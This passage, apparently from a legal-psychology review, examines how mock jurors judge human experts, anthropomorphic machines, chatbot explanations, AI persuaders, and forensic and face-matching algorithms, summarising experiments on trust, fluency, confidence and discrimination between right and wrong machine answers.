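In Younan and Martire's studies, the quality of the evidence affected persuasiveness more than likeability did, whereas Koehler and colleagues found that jurors in a realistic trial ignored scientific testing. The apparent conflict may arise because Younan and Martire changed eight things about the evidence at once, some of them easy to grasp. A juror needs no training to see what is wrong with a half-hour interview or an expert who already knew the defendant, but it is harder to see why an untested method is a problem when a seasoned examiner says it works. Even the low-quality evidence averaged about 55 out of 100 for persuasiveness in the first study, and quality did not significantly affect the sentences in either study.

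Displaying more knowledge may not help an expert. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, the more knowledgeable expert gave clearer and more substantial testimony and had better credentials. Students noticed the difference, but they did not trust this expert more or agree with the testimony more often. They also liked this expert less, with a likeability rating of 36 out of 50, compared with 40 for the less knowledgeable expert. The script may partly explain this, because the knowledgeable expert claimed to be unaware of ever having been wrong.

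In three studies, Gittings and colleagues asked a total of 1,853 mock jurors how satisfying they found an expert's explanation. The case was based on the real murder of a college student, and the expert testified that DNA on her car door matched the accused patrol officer. Each additional point of satisfaction on a 7-point scale was associated with 88% higher odds of a guilty verdict in the first study, 53% in the second and 44% in the third. The expert's education and gender had no reliable effect on verdicts. Jurors saw an expert with a doctorate as only slightly more expert than one with a bachelor's degree.

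The researchers interpret this as good news about jurors, who seem to respond more to what an expert says than to the expert. There are two reasons to be cautious. Participants gave their verdicts before rating the explanation, so some may have been satisfied with it because it supported a verdict they had already chosen. Also, none of the three studies varied the quality of the science.

The third study, with 738 participants, kept the expert's conclusion and its basis the same but rewrote the testimony for half of them so that the expert sounded hesitant and often said "like". That half found the science less satisfying (5.7 versus 6.1) and thought the expert had less expertise. The change had no significant overall effect on verdicts, although the analysis suggested a small indirect effect through perceived expertise.

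### Is a satisfying explanation more likely to be true?

A satisfying explanation is evidence for a conclusion only if true conclusions come with satisfying explanations more often than false ones do. They probably do to some extent, since an expert who does not understand the subject may struggle to explain it clearly. But jurors judge an explanation partly by whether they feel they understand it, and that feeling can arise without any explanation.

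In 2016, Sloman and Rabb gave people short news reports about made-up discoveries, such as glowing rocks. People thought they understood a discovery better when the report said that scientists understood it, even though the report did not explain how it worked. They called this the "community of knowledge" effect. It disappeared when people learned that the scientists' explanation was not available to them.

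Jones and Haga first repeated the experiment with 291 people and got the same effect. They then had 396 people read about a court hearing in which a forensic evaluator had used "Cognitive Intent Imaging", a technique they had made up, to assess whether a defendant had acted intentionally. Half read that the evaluator understood the science behind the technique and could explain it, and the other half read that the evaluator did not understand it. Neither group was given an explanation of the science.

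| What participants rated | Evaluator understood the technique | Evaluator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Their own understanding (1 to 5) | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Their trust in the technique (1 to 5) | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Weight given to the testimony (0 to 100) | 47 | 32 |
| Weight given to the technique (0 to 100) | 40 | 23 |

People should give less weight to an expert who admits to not understanding his or her own method, though real experts hardly ever admit it. People's sense that they understood the technique better themselves is harder to defend, because they had learned nothing about how it worked. The evaluator's experience, whether one year or more than 15, made no difference.

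The effect has limits. Even in the first group, most people knew they understood little, and 61% of all participants disagreed with the evaluator's opinion. Every group heard something about the evaluator's understanding, so the experiment cannot show whether claiming to understand a technique raises jurors' confidence or whether only the unusual admission lowers it.

People often think they understand how something works, but rate their understanding lower after trying to explain it. So a juror who feels convinced by an expert could try explaining the expert's method to another juror before relying on it.

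### Which cues are worth using

Jurors can't learn whether an expert is right from the expert's looks or gender, or from the quality of the sound. They can learn very little from friendliness, since Younan and Martire know of no evidence that likeable experts do sounder work. Arrogance may be slightly more informative when the expert refuses to admit any uncertainty, because that is a fault in the testimony itself.

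Confidence is harder to assess. Most research on whether it goes with accuracy concerns eyewitnesses. *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* (2013) calls confidence "a useful but imperfect indicator of truth". It becomes less useful when something other than the memory has raised it. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a hesitant witness could become confident by trial because an officer said the identification was correct. Experts may also grow surer for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Schweitzer notes that experience seems to predict experts' confidence but not their accuracy, which makes experience and confidence weaker cues than jurors assume.

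Credentials carry some information, particularly when they show training in the exact task at issue. But the judge has already decided that the witness is qualified, so a more prestigious degree may add little. A clear explanation is much more useful when it gives jurors something they can check, such as a step in the reasoning or a fact that other evidence could contradict, than when it only makes them feel that they understand.

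The best evidence of an expert's accuracy is how often that expert, using the same method, has been right in cases where the answer was known. Jurors may well use this information. In an earlier study that Younan and Martire describe, people judging an expert on how suspects walk paid particular attention to the expert's track record. But jurors can hear about a track record only if someone has tested the expert and a lawyer brings out the result.

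## How people respond to a machine that speaks like a person

Jurors respond to how confident, pleasant and fluent a human expert seems, and a developer can give a machine all of these qualities. Beale and Lawrence argue in *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom* that jurors will respond to these qualities in a machine too. Their argument rests on anthropomorphism, people's tendency to attribute human traits, motives or feelings to a machine. People do this instantly and without meaning to, even when they know the machine has no mind. A name, a voice or a face can strengthen the tendency without making the machine more accurate.

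Jurors might trust a pleasant machine too much. They might also assume it chose its actions freely, and blame it instead of the company that designed it. Beale and Lawrence add that jurors tend to prefer an eyewitness to stronger circumstantial evidence such as DNA, because a story told from one point of view is easy to picture. A car that described a crash aloud in a steady voice might have some of that advantage over a printed log with the same data.

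Beale and Lawrence admit that it is "a significant assumption" that these effects would carry over from the laboratory to the courtroom. Most of the experiments they cite are very unlike a trial.

### Robot faces, a talking car and robots in the room

In a 2006 experiment that Beale and Lawrence describe, researchers changed the proportions of a robot's face. People found a robot with big eyes warmer and more honest, and were more likely to follow its health advice. In a 2012 experiment, a robot wrongly refused to give people a $20 reward, and nearly two-thirds of them held it morally responsible.

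Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator for *The Mind in the Machine* (2014). One group drove an ordinary car. A second group used a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. A third group used the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris and a recorded female voice explained the features. During the second drive, another car pulled out and hit each participant's car.

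People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, by 0.48 standard deviations, and blamed it less for the crash. But the trust score combined a questionnaire with people's heart rates and how startled they looked during the crash. On the questionnaire alone, the difference between the two self-driving cars was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). People filled in that questionnaire before the crash, although Beale and Lawrence write that they reported more trust in Iris after it.

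The clearest result is that people were calmer in the car with a name and a voice. Jurors have a different task. They must decide whether a statement is true, and their own safety does not depend on the machine. The result about blame is also hard to apply to a lawsuit, because the other driver in the study had obviously caused the crash.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experimental works that compared robots in the room with robots or animated characters on a screen. The robots in the room were generally more persuasive, and people viewed them more positively. People responded no differently to a robot on a screen than to an animated character. Li looked at the direction of the results, so the survey does not show how large the advantage of physical presence is. Courts are much more likely to receive AI output on paper or on a screen than from a robot in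 the witness box, so this advantage would rarely matter.

In another experiment from 2015, researchers asked people to hit a small bug-like robot with a mallet. People were more reluctant when they had been told that the robot was called Frank and was friendly and easily distracted. A backstory can apparently create sympathy for a machine, but sympathy is different from belief. None of the experiments with the mallet, the car and the robot's face included an opposing lawyer who pointed out the machine's faults.

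### Chatbots that seem human

A newer study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, suggests that making a machine seem human does not always make people trust it. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Although the participants knew it was a chatbot, 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked what made it seem humanlike or not, about a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

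The researchers then gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of the chatbot. The most humanlike version had a human name, used casual language, varied the speed of its replies and behaved warmly. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and a neutral, factual tone. People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but no higher for intelligence or competence. Trust, which the researchers measured with a survey and a game played for real money, rose only among some groups of users.

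This weakens one step in Beale and Lawrence's argument, since jurors could see a machine as humanlike without thinking it more competent. But the conversations were about harmless topics, and the chatbot had no human voice. Jurors could also trust a machine too much simply because its answers are well written, without thinking of it as a person.

### What people infer from a chatbot's answer

A language model's written answer usually omits the probability the model assigned to that answer, which could help a juror. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with how confident people were in the answer when they saw only the model's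 written explanation.

In total, 301 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, as most jurors would.

The models' own confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

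The researchers then told the models how sure to sound and how much to write. People trusted an answer more when it began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure", and they trusted longer explanations more. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest answers gave only the choice and how sure the model was. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people ranked the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the barest answers, and the researchers found no good evidence that this difference was real.

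Steyvers and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, as when "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In these ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so a chatbot built to match its wording to its confidence might do better or worse.

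A court could not assume that a chatbot's wording matched its confidence. In the experiment, a simple instruction made a model sound sure or unsure of the same answer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that how five commercial models expressed uncertainty depended heavily on the subject and the context of the conversation. A party preparing for trial could therefore keep rewording its questions until the chatbot sounded certain. The opponent would not know this without seeing the earlier attempts.

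Displaying uncertainty in other ways can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, found that marking the uncertain words in an answer made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertain relationships led people to click fewer links and search the web less. Some people apparently used the marks instead of checking. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

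Citations can also create unearned trust. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), earlier experiments show that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or do not exist. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that people may catch more wrong answers when they can open the sources. Jurors are generally not allowed to do their own research, so they would depend on the opposing lawyer to check the citations.

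### Why fluency loses its value

A human expert's fluency can be a fair cue that the expert is right. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert explains things smoothly 80% of the time when right and 40% of the time when wrong. A smooth explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a juror who began with a 50% belief in the expert's conclusion should raise it to about 67% after hearing one.

A language model, by contrast, learns to produce well-formed text whether or not the content is true. If it writes smoothly 98% of the time both when it is right and when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the juror should stay at 50%. Jurors who judge the machine as they would a person will still move to 67%. The mistake may be hard to notice because the same rule works reasonably well on people.

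The content of an answer can still reveal an error, such as a contradiction or an implausible step. That may be why people in Steyvers and colleagues' study did slightly better than guessing. Beale and Lawrence are more hopeful about machines that record events, and suggest that such a machine's confidence could be a strong sign of accuracy. A court would need test results to know whether it is, just as it would for a machine built to hesitate when unsure.

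The models Steyvers and colleagues tested are now old, and current models get more of these questions right. Trusting them is therefore more reasonable in general, but people may still be unable to spot the errors that remain.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans. They used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

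In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind they had. The human persuaders had cash incentives, and the debaters among them also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic.

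| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

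The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its average reply was 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

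People barely noticed when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. People had much the same difficulty in Steyvers and colleagues' study, which used older models and a different task.

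A trial differs from these conversations in ways that should help jurors. The researchers told the AI to persuade, and nobody argued against it, whereas in a trial the opposing side can reply. Lawyers also often limit a witness to short answers. The experiment suggests that short answers would remove much of an AI's advantage, though the slowed-down AI still equaled some of the best debaters in the world. Hackenburg and colleagues note that humans may do better face to face, in settings such as courtrooms.

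Other features of the experiment are less reassuring. The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and courts often choose jurors who know little about the case. The AI's effect shrank from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, but jurors give their verdict soon after hearing the evidence. Telling jurors that a statement came from AI may not make them more careful, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

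### The avatars already heard in court

In 2025, AI-generated figures spoke on behalf of people in courts in Arizona and New York, though neither figure was a witness.

Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in 2021. After a jury convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, presented a video at the sentencing in May 2025. It showed an AI-generated likeness of her brother, with an imitation of his voice, speaking words she had written. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation and expressed forgiveness toward Horcasitas. The judge said he "loved that AI" and had heard the forgiveness in it. He imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, one year more than prosecutors had requested.

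The video was a victim impact statement, which tells a judge how a crime has affected people. The jury had already decided that Horcasitas was guilty, and nobody offered the video as proof of how the shooting happened. In Arizona, people who make these statements do not do so as witnesses, and the defense cannot cross-examine them. Wales wrote the script from what she believed her brother would have said, so it did not present the AI's own conclusions.

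The judge's remarks still matter for the argument about anthropomorphism because he knew the video was artificial, yet spoke of the forgiveness almost as if it had come from Pelkey. He may only have meant that it fitted what he had heard about Pelkey's character. Nothing about the heavier sentence suggests that the message made him more lenient, and one case can't show what he would have done without it.

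The New York avatar appeared in March 2025, in an appeal over an employment dispute. Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself, had permission to play a video of his argument. The video showed a younger man, and when a judge asked who the man was, Dewald said he had generated him with AI. The judges had the video turned off within seconds and criticized Dewald for not telling them beforehand.

Dewald's avatar presented argument, not evidence, as did the Illinois lawyer who read out a chatbot's replies. Appeals courts generally work from the record of the earlier proceedings and do not hear new witnesses. Dewald later apologized and said he had hoped the avatar would deliver his argument without his usual mumbling and stumbling.

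### Would well-spoken machines make trials fairer?

One argument for machines that speak well comes from Beale and Lawrence, who suggest that if every machine witness made a good impression, jurors would no longer discount testimony because the speaker was unattractive, inarticulate or of a particular race.

*Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases* (2025) is a limited test of this idea. In London, 703 people each watched a two-minute video of a woman testifying about a burglary. She was German, Mexican or Lebanese, and spoke with either a standard American accent or an accent from her country. Some saw a real woman, and others saw an animated avatar made to look like her, with the same recorded voice.

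Accent made no overall difference, but people rated one of the human witnesses, a Lebanese woman, lower when she spoke with a Lebanese accent than when she spoke with an American one. They also rated her lower than the avatar that used the same Lebanese-accented recording, so animation may have prevented the lower rating.

The evidence is limited because the effect appeared for only one of the three nationalities. The paper is also inconsistent about whether avatars scored higher overall. They did according to its summary, but the difference was non-significant according to its description of the participants. The researchers finished collecting data in 2018 and used obvious cartoons of human eyewitnesses, so people might respond differently to a realistic figure presenting an AI system's own conclusions.

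Even if the effect is real, it would make a trial fairer only if both sides benefited from it. Suppose a trucking company's onboard system describes a crash in the voice of a news anchor, and the injured driver contradicts it in a heavy accent. The driver still faces any prejudice jurors have, but now against more polished testimony. Replacing some human witnesses with well-spoken machines could therefore put the remaining ones at a greater disadvantage.

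**Unequal access.** Beale and Lawrence recognize that their argument assumes equal access to the technology. Richer parties are more likely to have machine evidence and could pay for the most persuasive design. But access may spread as people own more devices that record what happens around them. For example, a driver whose car had recorded the crash would not need to buy machine evidence.

Persuasive AI may not remain something only the rich can afford. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* describes a study with nearly 77,000 British participants. The study found that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones.

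But the model is only part of the cost, and a wealthy company could still outspend its opponent on testing voices and scripts with mock jurors. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for, a problem that equal access would not solve. If both sides in a lawsuit depended on the same company's model, that company could favor one of them.

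If courts required both parties to use the same plain text format, they would also get much of the equalizing benefit without a contest over design. A length limit would make it harder to win jurors over with the number of claims. Neither rule would help human witnesses, whom jurors would still judge by how they look and sound.

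## Whether fact-finders believe a computer over a person

Jurors sometimes have to decide whether to believe a computer or a person who contradicts it, as when accounting software shows a shortfall but the shopkeeper denies taking any money. Two well-known findings in psychology bear on this decision and seem at first to conflict.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reported five experiments on forecasting. In some of them, people used application files to predict how well business students had done, then chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Many rejected it even though they had seen it outperform the person.

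Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments that pointed the other way. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a number from a picture and forecasting how popular songs would be. The researchers measured how far people changed their initial answers after receiving advice.

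Dietvorst and colleagues tested how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, while Logg's participants received advice without learning whether it was right. Logg and colleagues complain that other writers cite the 2015 Dietvorst paper as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. Both results could be true if people trust an algorithm at first but quickly lose that trust once they see it make a mistake.

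Like Logg's participants, a juror usually has one output to consider and no way of learning whether it is correct. The opposing lawyer can try to show that the system made mistakes in other cases, but only if somebody has found them. Even then, jurors might overreact to them, as Dietvorst's participants did when they rejected the better forecaster.

Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Experienced professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. A judge who is confident in their own judgment may therefore be no better than a jury at evaluating machine evidence.

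Later research has not found a clear preference for either humans or computers. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings divided about equally. When they learned something about the algorithm, many shifted toward it, but many did not. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people preferred algorithms for tasks that seemed difficult and resisted them when they considered themselves experts. If jurors behave the same way, they will probably defer to software most readily on subjects such as DNA, where they are least able to notice an error.

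### Trust and discrimination

A court needs jurors to believe accurate AI testimony more often than inaccurate testimony. Psychologists call this ability discrimination, and measuring jurors' average trust in AI does not test for it.

Suppose one group of jurors believes a machine 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. A second group believes 70% of the machine's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The first group is more trusting, but its belief doesn't help predict whether the machine is right, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. The second group's belief has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

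Which group makes fewer mistakes depends on how often the machine is right. If it is right in 90 cases out of 100, the trusting jurors judge 74 correctly, accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones. The discriminating jurors judge only 70 correctly, because they reject more of the right answers. If the machine is right in 60 cases out of 100, the trusting jurors judge only 56 correctly, while the discriminating jurors still judge 70 correctly.

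So indiscriminately trusting a very accurate machine can be a reasonable policy overall. It is still hard on people whose cases the machine gets wrong, since the trusting jurors believe 8 out of every 10 errors and the discriminating jurors believe 3. The policy is also reasonable only if somebody has established that the machine is accurate, which jurors cannot do by looking at its output.

An experiment can measure how well people tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones only if it includes both. Most experiments set in courtrooms do not include both. Steyvers and colleagues did so with chatbots, and found that people could rank right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

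### A bullet-matching algorithm before mock jurors

*Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) reports the closest experiment to an ordinary trial with machine evidence. A gun barrel scratches the bullets fired through it, and firearms examiners compare these scratches by eye. The experiment's algorithm compares three-dimensional scans of the scratches and produces a match score between 0 and 1.

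The researchers analyzed answers from 569 American adults who had read a transcript about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in his car. Depending on the transcript, the examiner said that the bullet matched the gun, that it did not, or that the result was inconclusive. For about half of the participants, the examiner had also used the algorithm, and one of its developers explained how it worked. Some transcripts included pictures.

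Rogers and Vanderplas found no difference in credibility or reliability ratings between transcripts with the algorithm and those without it. Participants rated nearly everything highly. Across all transcripts, 89% put the reliability of the examiner's own comparison in the top two of seven categories. Of the 259 people who read about the algorithm, 250 found the developer moderately or extremely credible.

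This does not show that the algorithm had no effect, because almost everyone already gave the examiner top marks, which left no room for an algorithm to raise them. The researchers recognize this problem and suggest that a future transcript give people more reason for doubt, for instance through tougher cross-examination about error rates.

The participants responded sensibly to the evidence. When it showed a match, 62% would have convicted, compared with 7% when the result was inconclusive and 5% when the bullet did not match. The researchers had worried that people would mistake the match score for the probability that the defendant was guilty, but they saw no sign of this. Participants said they understood the algorithm less well than the examiner's method, but they still found the evidence reliable.

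The algorithm always agreed with the examiner, so participants never had to choose between believing a computer and believing a person. Because the algorithm was also never wrong, they had no chance to show whether they could tell a good match score from a bad one.

Rogers and Vanderplas review older research that gives some reason to doubt that lay people can judge the strength of forensic evidence. In a 2018 experiment on fingerprint software, the reported match ranged from 10 to 100,000 times more likely if the prints came from the same person, but people's estimates of whether the defendant had left the print did not differ significantly. In a 2001 experiment on DNA, people were more likely to believe that the suspect was the source when they saw a number as a probability than when they saw the same number as a frequency, although the format should not have mattered.

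### When the AI is wrong about guilt

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) did give people wrong answers in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each considered three criminal cases. Each case had seven short witness statements, all pointing toward guilt or all toward innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third. Nobody told the participants how accurate it was.

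Half of the participants saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgment. The other half judged first and saw the AI's rating afterward. Both groups rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. For the case where the AI was wrong, the table shows how many participants gave the answer the witnesses supported.

| Order | Own judgment, with the AI's rating off the screen | Confirming or changing the AI's rating |
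|---|---|---|
| Judged first, then saw the AI | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI first, then judged | 37% | 34% |

Making their own judgment first helped people only until they saw the AI's answer. After that, they were not significantly more accurate than people who had seen the answer from the start.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong rating, but 67 (45%) moved to "medium", although all of the witnesses pointed the same way. These 67 seem to have treated the AI as one more witness whose view had to be given some weight. In a criminal trial, such a compromise would favor the defendant if the AI wrongly suggested innocence, because the jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. If the AI wrongly suggested guilt, the compromise could add suspicion to a case that had none.

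The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and clearer witness statements. This time participants gave their own judgments of the probability of guilt, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong answer and 28 among people who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the ratings were 80 and 71. Right answers from the AI made no significant difference, probably because the witness statements made the cases easy.

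Agudo and colleagues did not include a human adviser who made the same mistakes as the AI. Their results therefore show that a wrong opinion influences people, but not that it influences them more when it comes from a computer than from a person. The participants also heard no lawyer challenge the AI, and the AI rated the defendant's overall guilt, whereas courts usually receive narrower outputs, such as a facial-recognition match.

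Earlier studies gave more support to having people judge before they see the machine's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe one in which people making predictions about defendants awaiting trial were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. In another, on the carbohydrates in meals, people who answered first were less likely to follow an AI's mistakes, though they still followed some. A juror could write down a provisional view before hearing the machine evidence, but in many trials would have little to base it on at that point.

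People may defer to computers more at work than they do in experiments. Catalonia uses a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. According to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The disagreement rate covers prisoners of every risk level, so it does not show how many of the system's mistakes officials accept. But it suggests that human review may change very few of a machine's answers.

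### Face matching

Experiments on matching faces can directly compare a computer's influence with a person's. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), volunteers looked at 12 pairs of photographs and said how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The analysis covered 343 of the 376 volunteers. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label saying "same person" or "different people", which they were told came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

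The labels still changed people's answers. When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same person 25% of the time if the label said "same" and 17% of the time if it said "different". When the photographs did show the same person, volunteers recognized this 72% of the time with a "same" label and 66% with a "different" label. On the seven-point scale, the labels moved the average answer by 0.39 points, which is modest but could matter in a close case.

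Howard and colleagues analyzed the change using signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart from how much evidence the person demands before choosing one. The labels affected how much resemblance people required before calling two faces a match, but did not measurably affect how well they could tell matching faces from non-matching ones. A juror who has heard about a facial-recognition match may look at the photographs just as carefully and still accept a weaker likeness.

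A label had the same effect whether people thought it came from a computer or from a human. Yet beforehand, 18% of volunteers had said they did not trust other people to identify someone, and only 8% had said this about computers. Asking jurors whether they trust computers may therefore reveal little about how much a computer's answer will sway them.

Kokje and colleagues showed people the answers of a real face-matching algorithm, including its mistakes. The algorithm was about 93% accurate. In their first experiment, 94 people judged 192 pairs of faces, and were about 19 percentage points more accurate when the algorithm was right than when it was wrong. In their third experiment, with 75 people, the gap was 29 points. Some of this gap must come from the faces, since a pair that an algorithm gets wrong is often hard for a person too. Howard's experiment avoids this problem because the same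 pairs appeared with both labels.

In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the algorithm was 95% accurate, told them it was 70% accurate, or told them nothing about its accuracy. This made no significant difference to how well people did, whether the algorithm was right or wrong. In the third experiment, everyone also saw the algorithm's similarity score for half of the pairs. The scores made people more certain and helped them slightly when the algorithm was right, but not when it was wrong.

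When the algorithm was wrong, its score tended to be close to the cut-off between a match and a non-match, so a person who knew the cut-off could have treated such scores with suspicion. An expert who gives jurors a similarity score should therefore also tell them which scores are borderline.

People can learn something about a system's accuracy from experience. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which people relied more on the better of two algorithms even when nobody had told them which was better. But people in these experiments judge dozens of pairs, while a juror may see only one match. Experience can also mislead people. In a 2018 study, people who had first seen only correct answers from an algorithm, and had received feedback, made more errors when it later began to give wrong ones. Telling people to ignore the algorithm did not remove its influence, which suggests that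 warning juries may not be enough.

A machine's score does not always change the final decision. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a picture of a robber with three candidates that facial-recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the top-scoring candidate's resemblance to the robber at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the other two. But they were about equally likely to pick each of the three as the culprit.

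In a second task, the same people saw background information instead of scores. Of those who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, compared with the third expected from an even split. The criminal history was apparently more persuasive than a computer's score, but the comparison is uncertain because the candidates were white in the first task and Black in the second.

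More worryingly, 74% of participants chose one of the candidates in the task with scores, even though none of them was the robber, as far as the researchers knew. Being on the software's list was enough to make a stranger look like a plausible suspect.

### A judge against an AI, and an expert who used one

In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges and help to decide sentences as well as verdicts. In two online experiments reported in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked people to read about a killing within a family and choose between prison and a suspended sentence on an eight-point scale. A judge recommended one and an AI recommended the other.

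People were much more lenient when there were mitigating circumstances, but whether the judge or the AI had recommended leniency made no significant difference. The researchers had expected people to side with the judge when the case called for sympathy, as when a woman had killed a husband who beat her.

Watamura and colleagues interpret this as equal deference to both. But every participant read two opposite recommendations, so the results would look the same if people had ignored both. A comparison group that read no recommendations would have shown which explanation was right.

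The main analyses also excluded more than half of the participants in each experiment because they failed at least one of three questions about the case. This left 787 of 1,735 people in the first experiment and 860 of 1,731 in the second. In addition, choosing a sentence is a moral decision, whereas a fact-finder deciding whether a machine is right about a DNA sample faces a question with a correct answer.

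Other research on AI in legal decisions is mixed. Watamura and colleagues cite one experiment in which people thought a human judge's decision was fairer than a robot's, and another in which 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions. In a third, about a robbery and killing, people followed sentencing advice from both an AI and human experts, but gave the humans more weight when they wanted a heavier sentence.

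Jurors may trust a human expert less if they learn that the expert relied on AI. In *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student research project at the University of Lynchburg in Virginia, people read about a trial of a defendant with psychopathic traits and rated the expert witness. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly after they learned that the expert had used AI.

This is weak evidence. The published abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the drop, and confidence might have dropped partly because participants were told there was a reason to reconsider the expert. Even a large drop would not show good judgment, because confidence should depend on whether the AI was suitable for the task. Requiring experts to disclose their use of AI could penalize a careful expert who used a tested tool as much as a careless one who used a chatbot.

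### The newest experiments

Mock-juror research on AI is growing, but recent experiments mostly don't test whether people believe a computer over a person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines who should pay when a generative AI system causes harm. About a third of its 199 American participants assigned some of the fault to the AI itself. When they learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often moved that share to the victim or the system's user. Jurors may therefore treat an AI as a responsible actor, but the participants did not have to decide whether anything it said was true.

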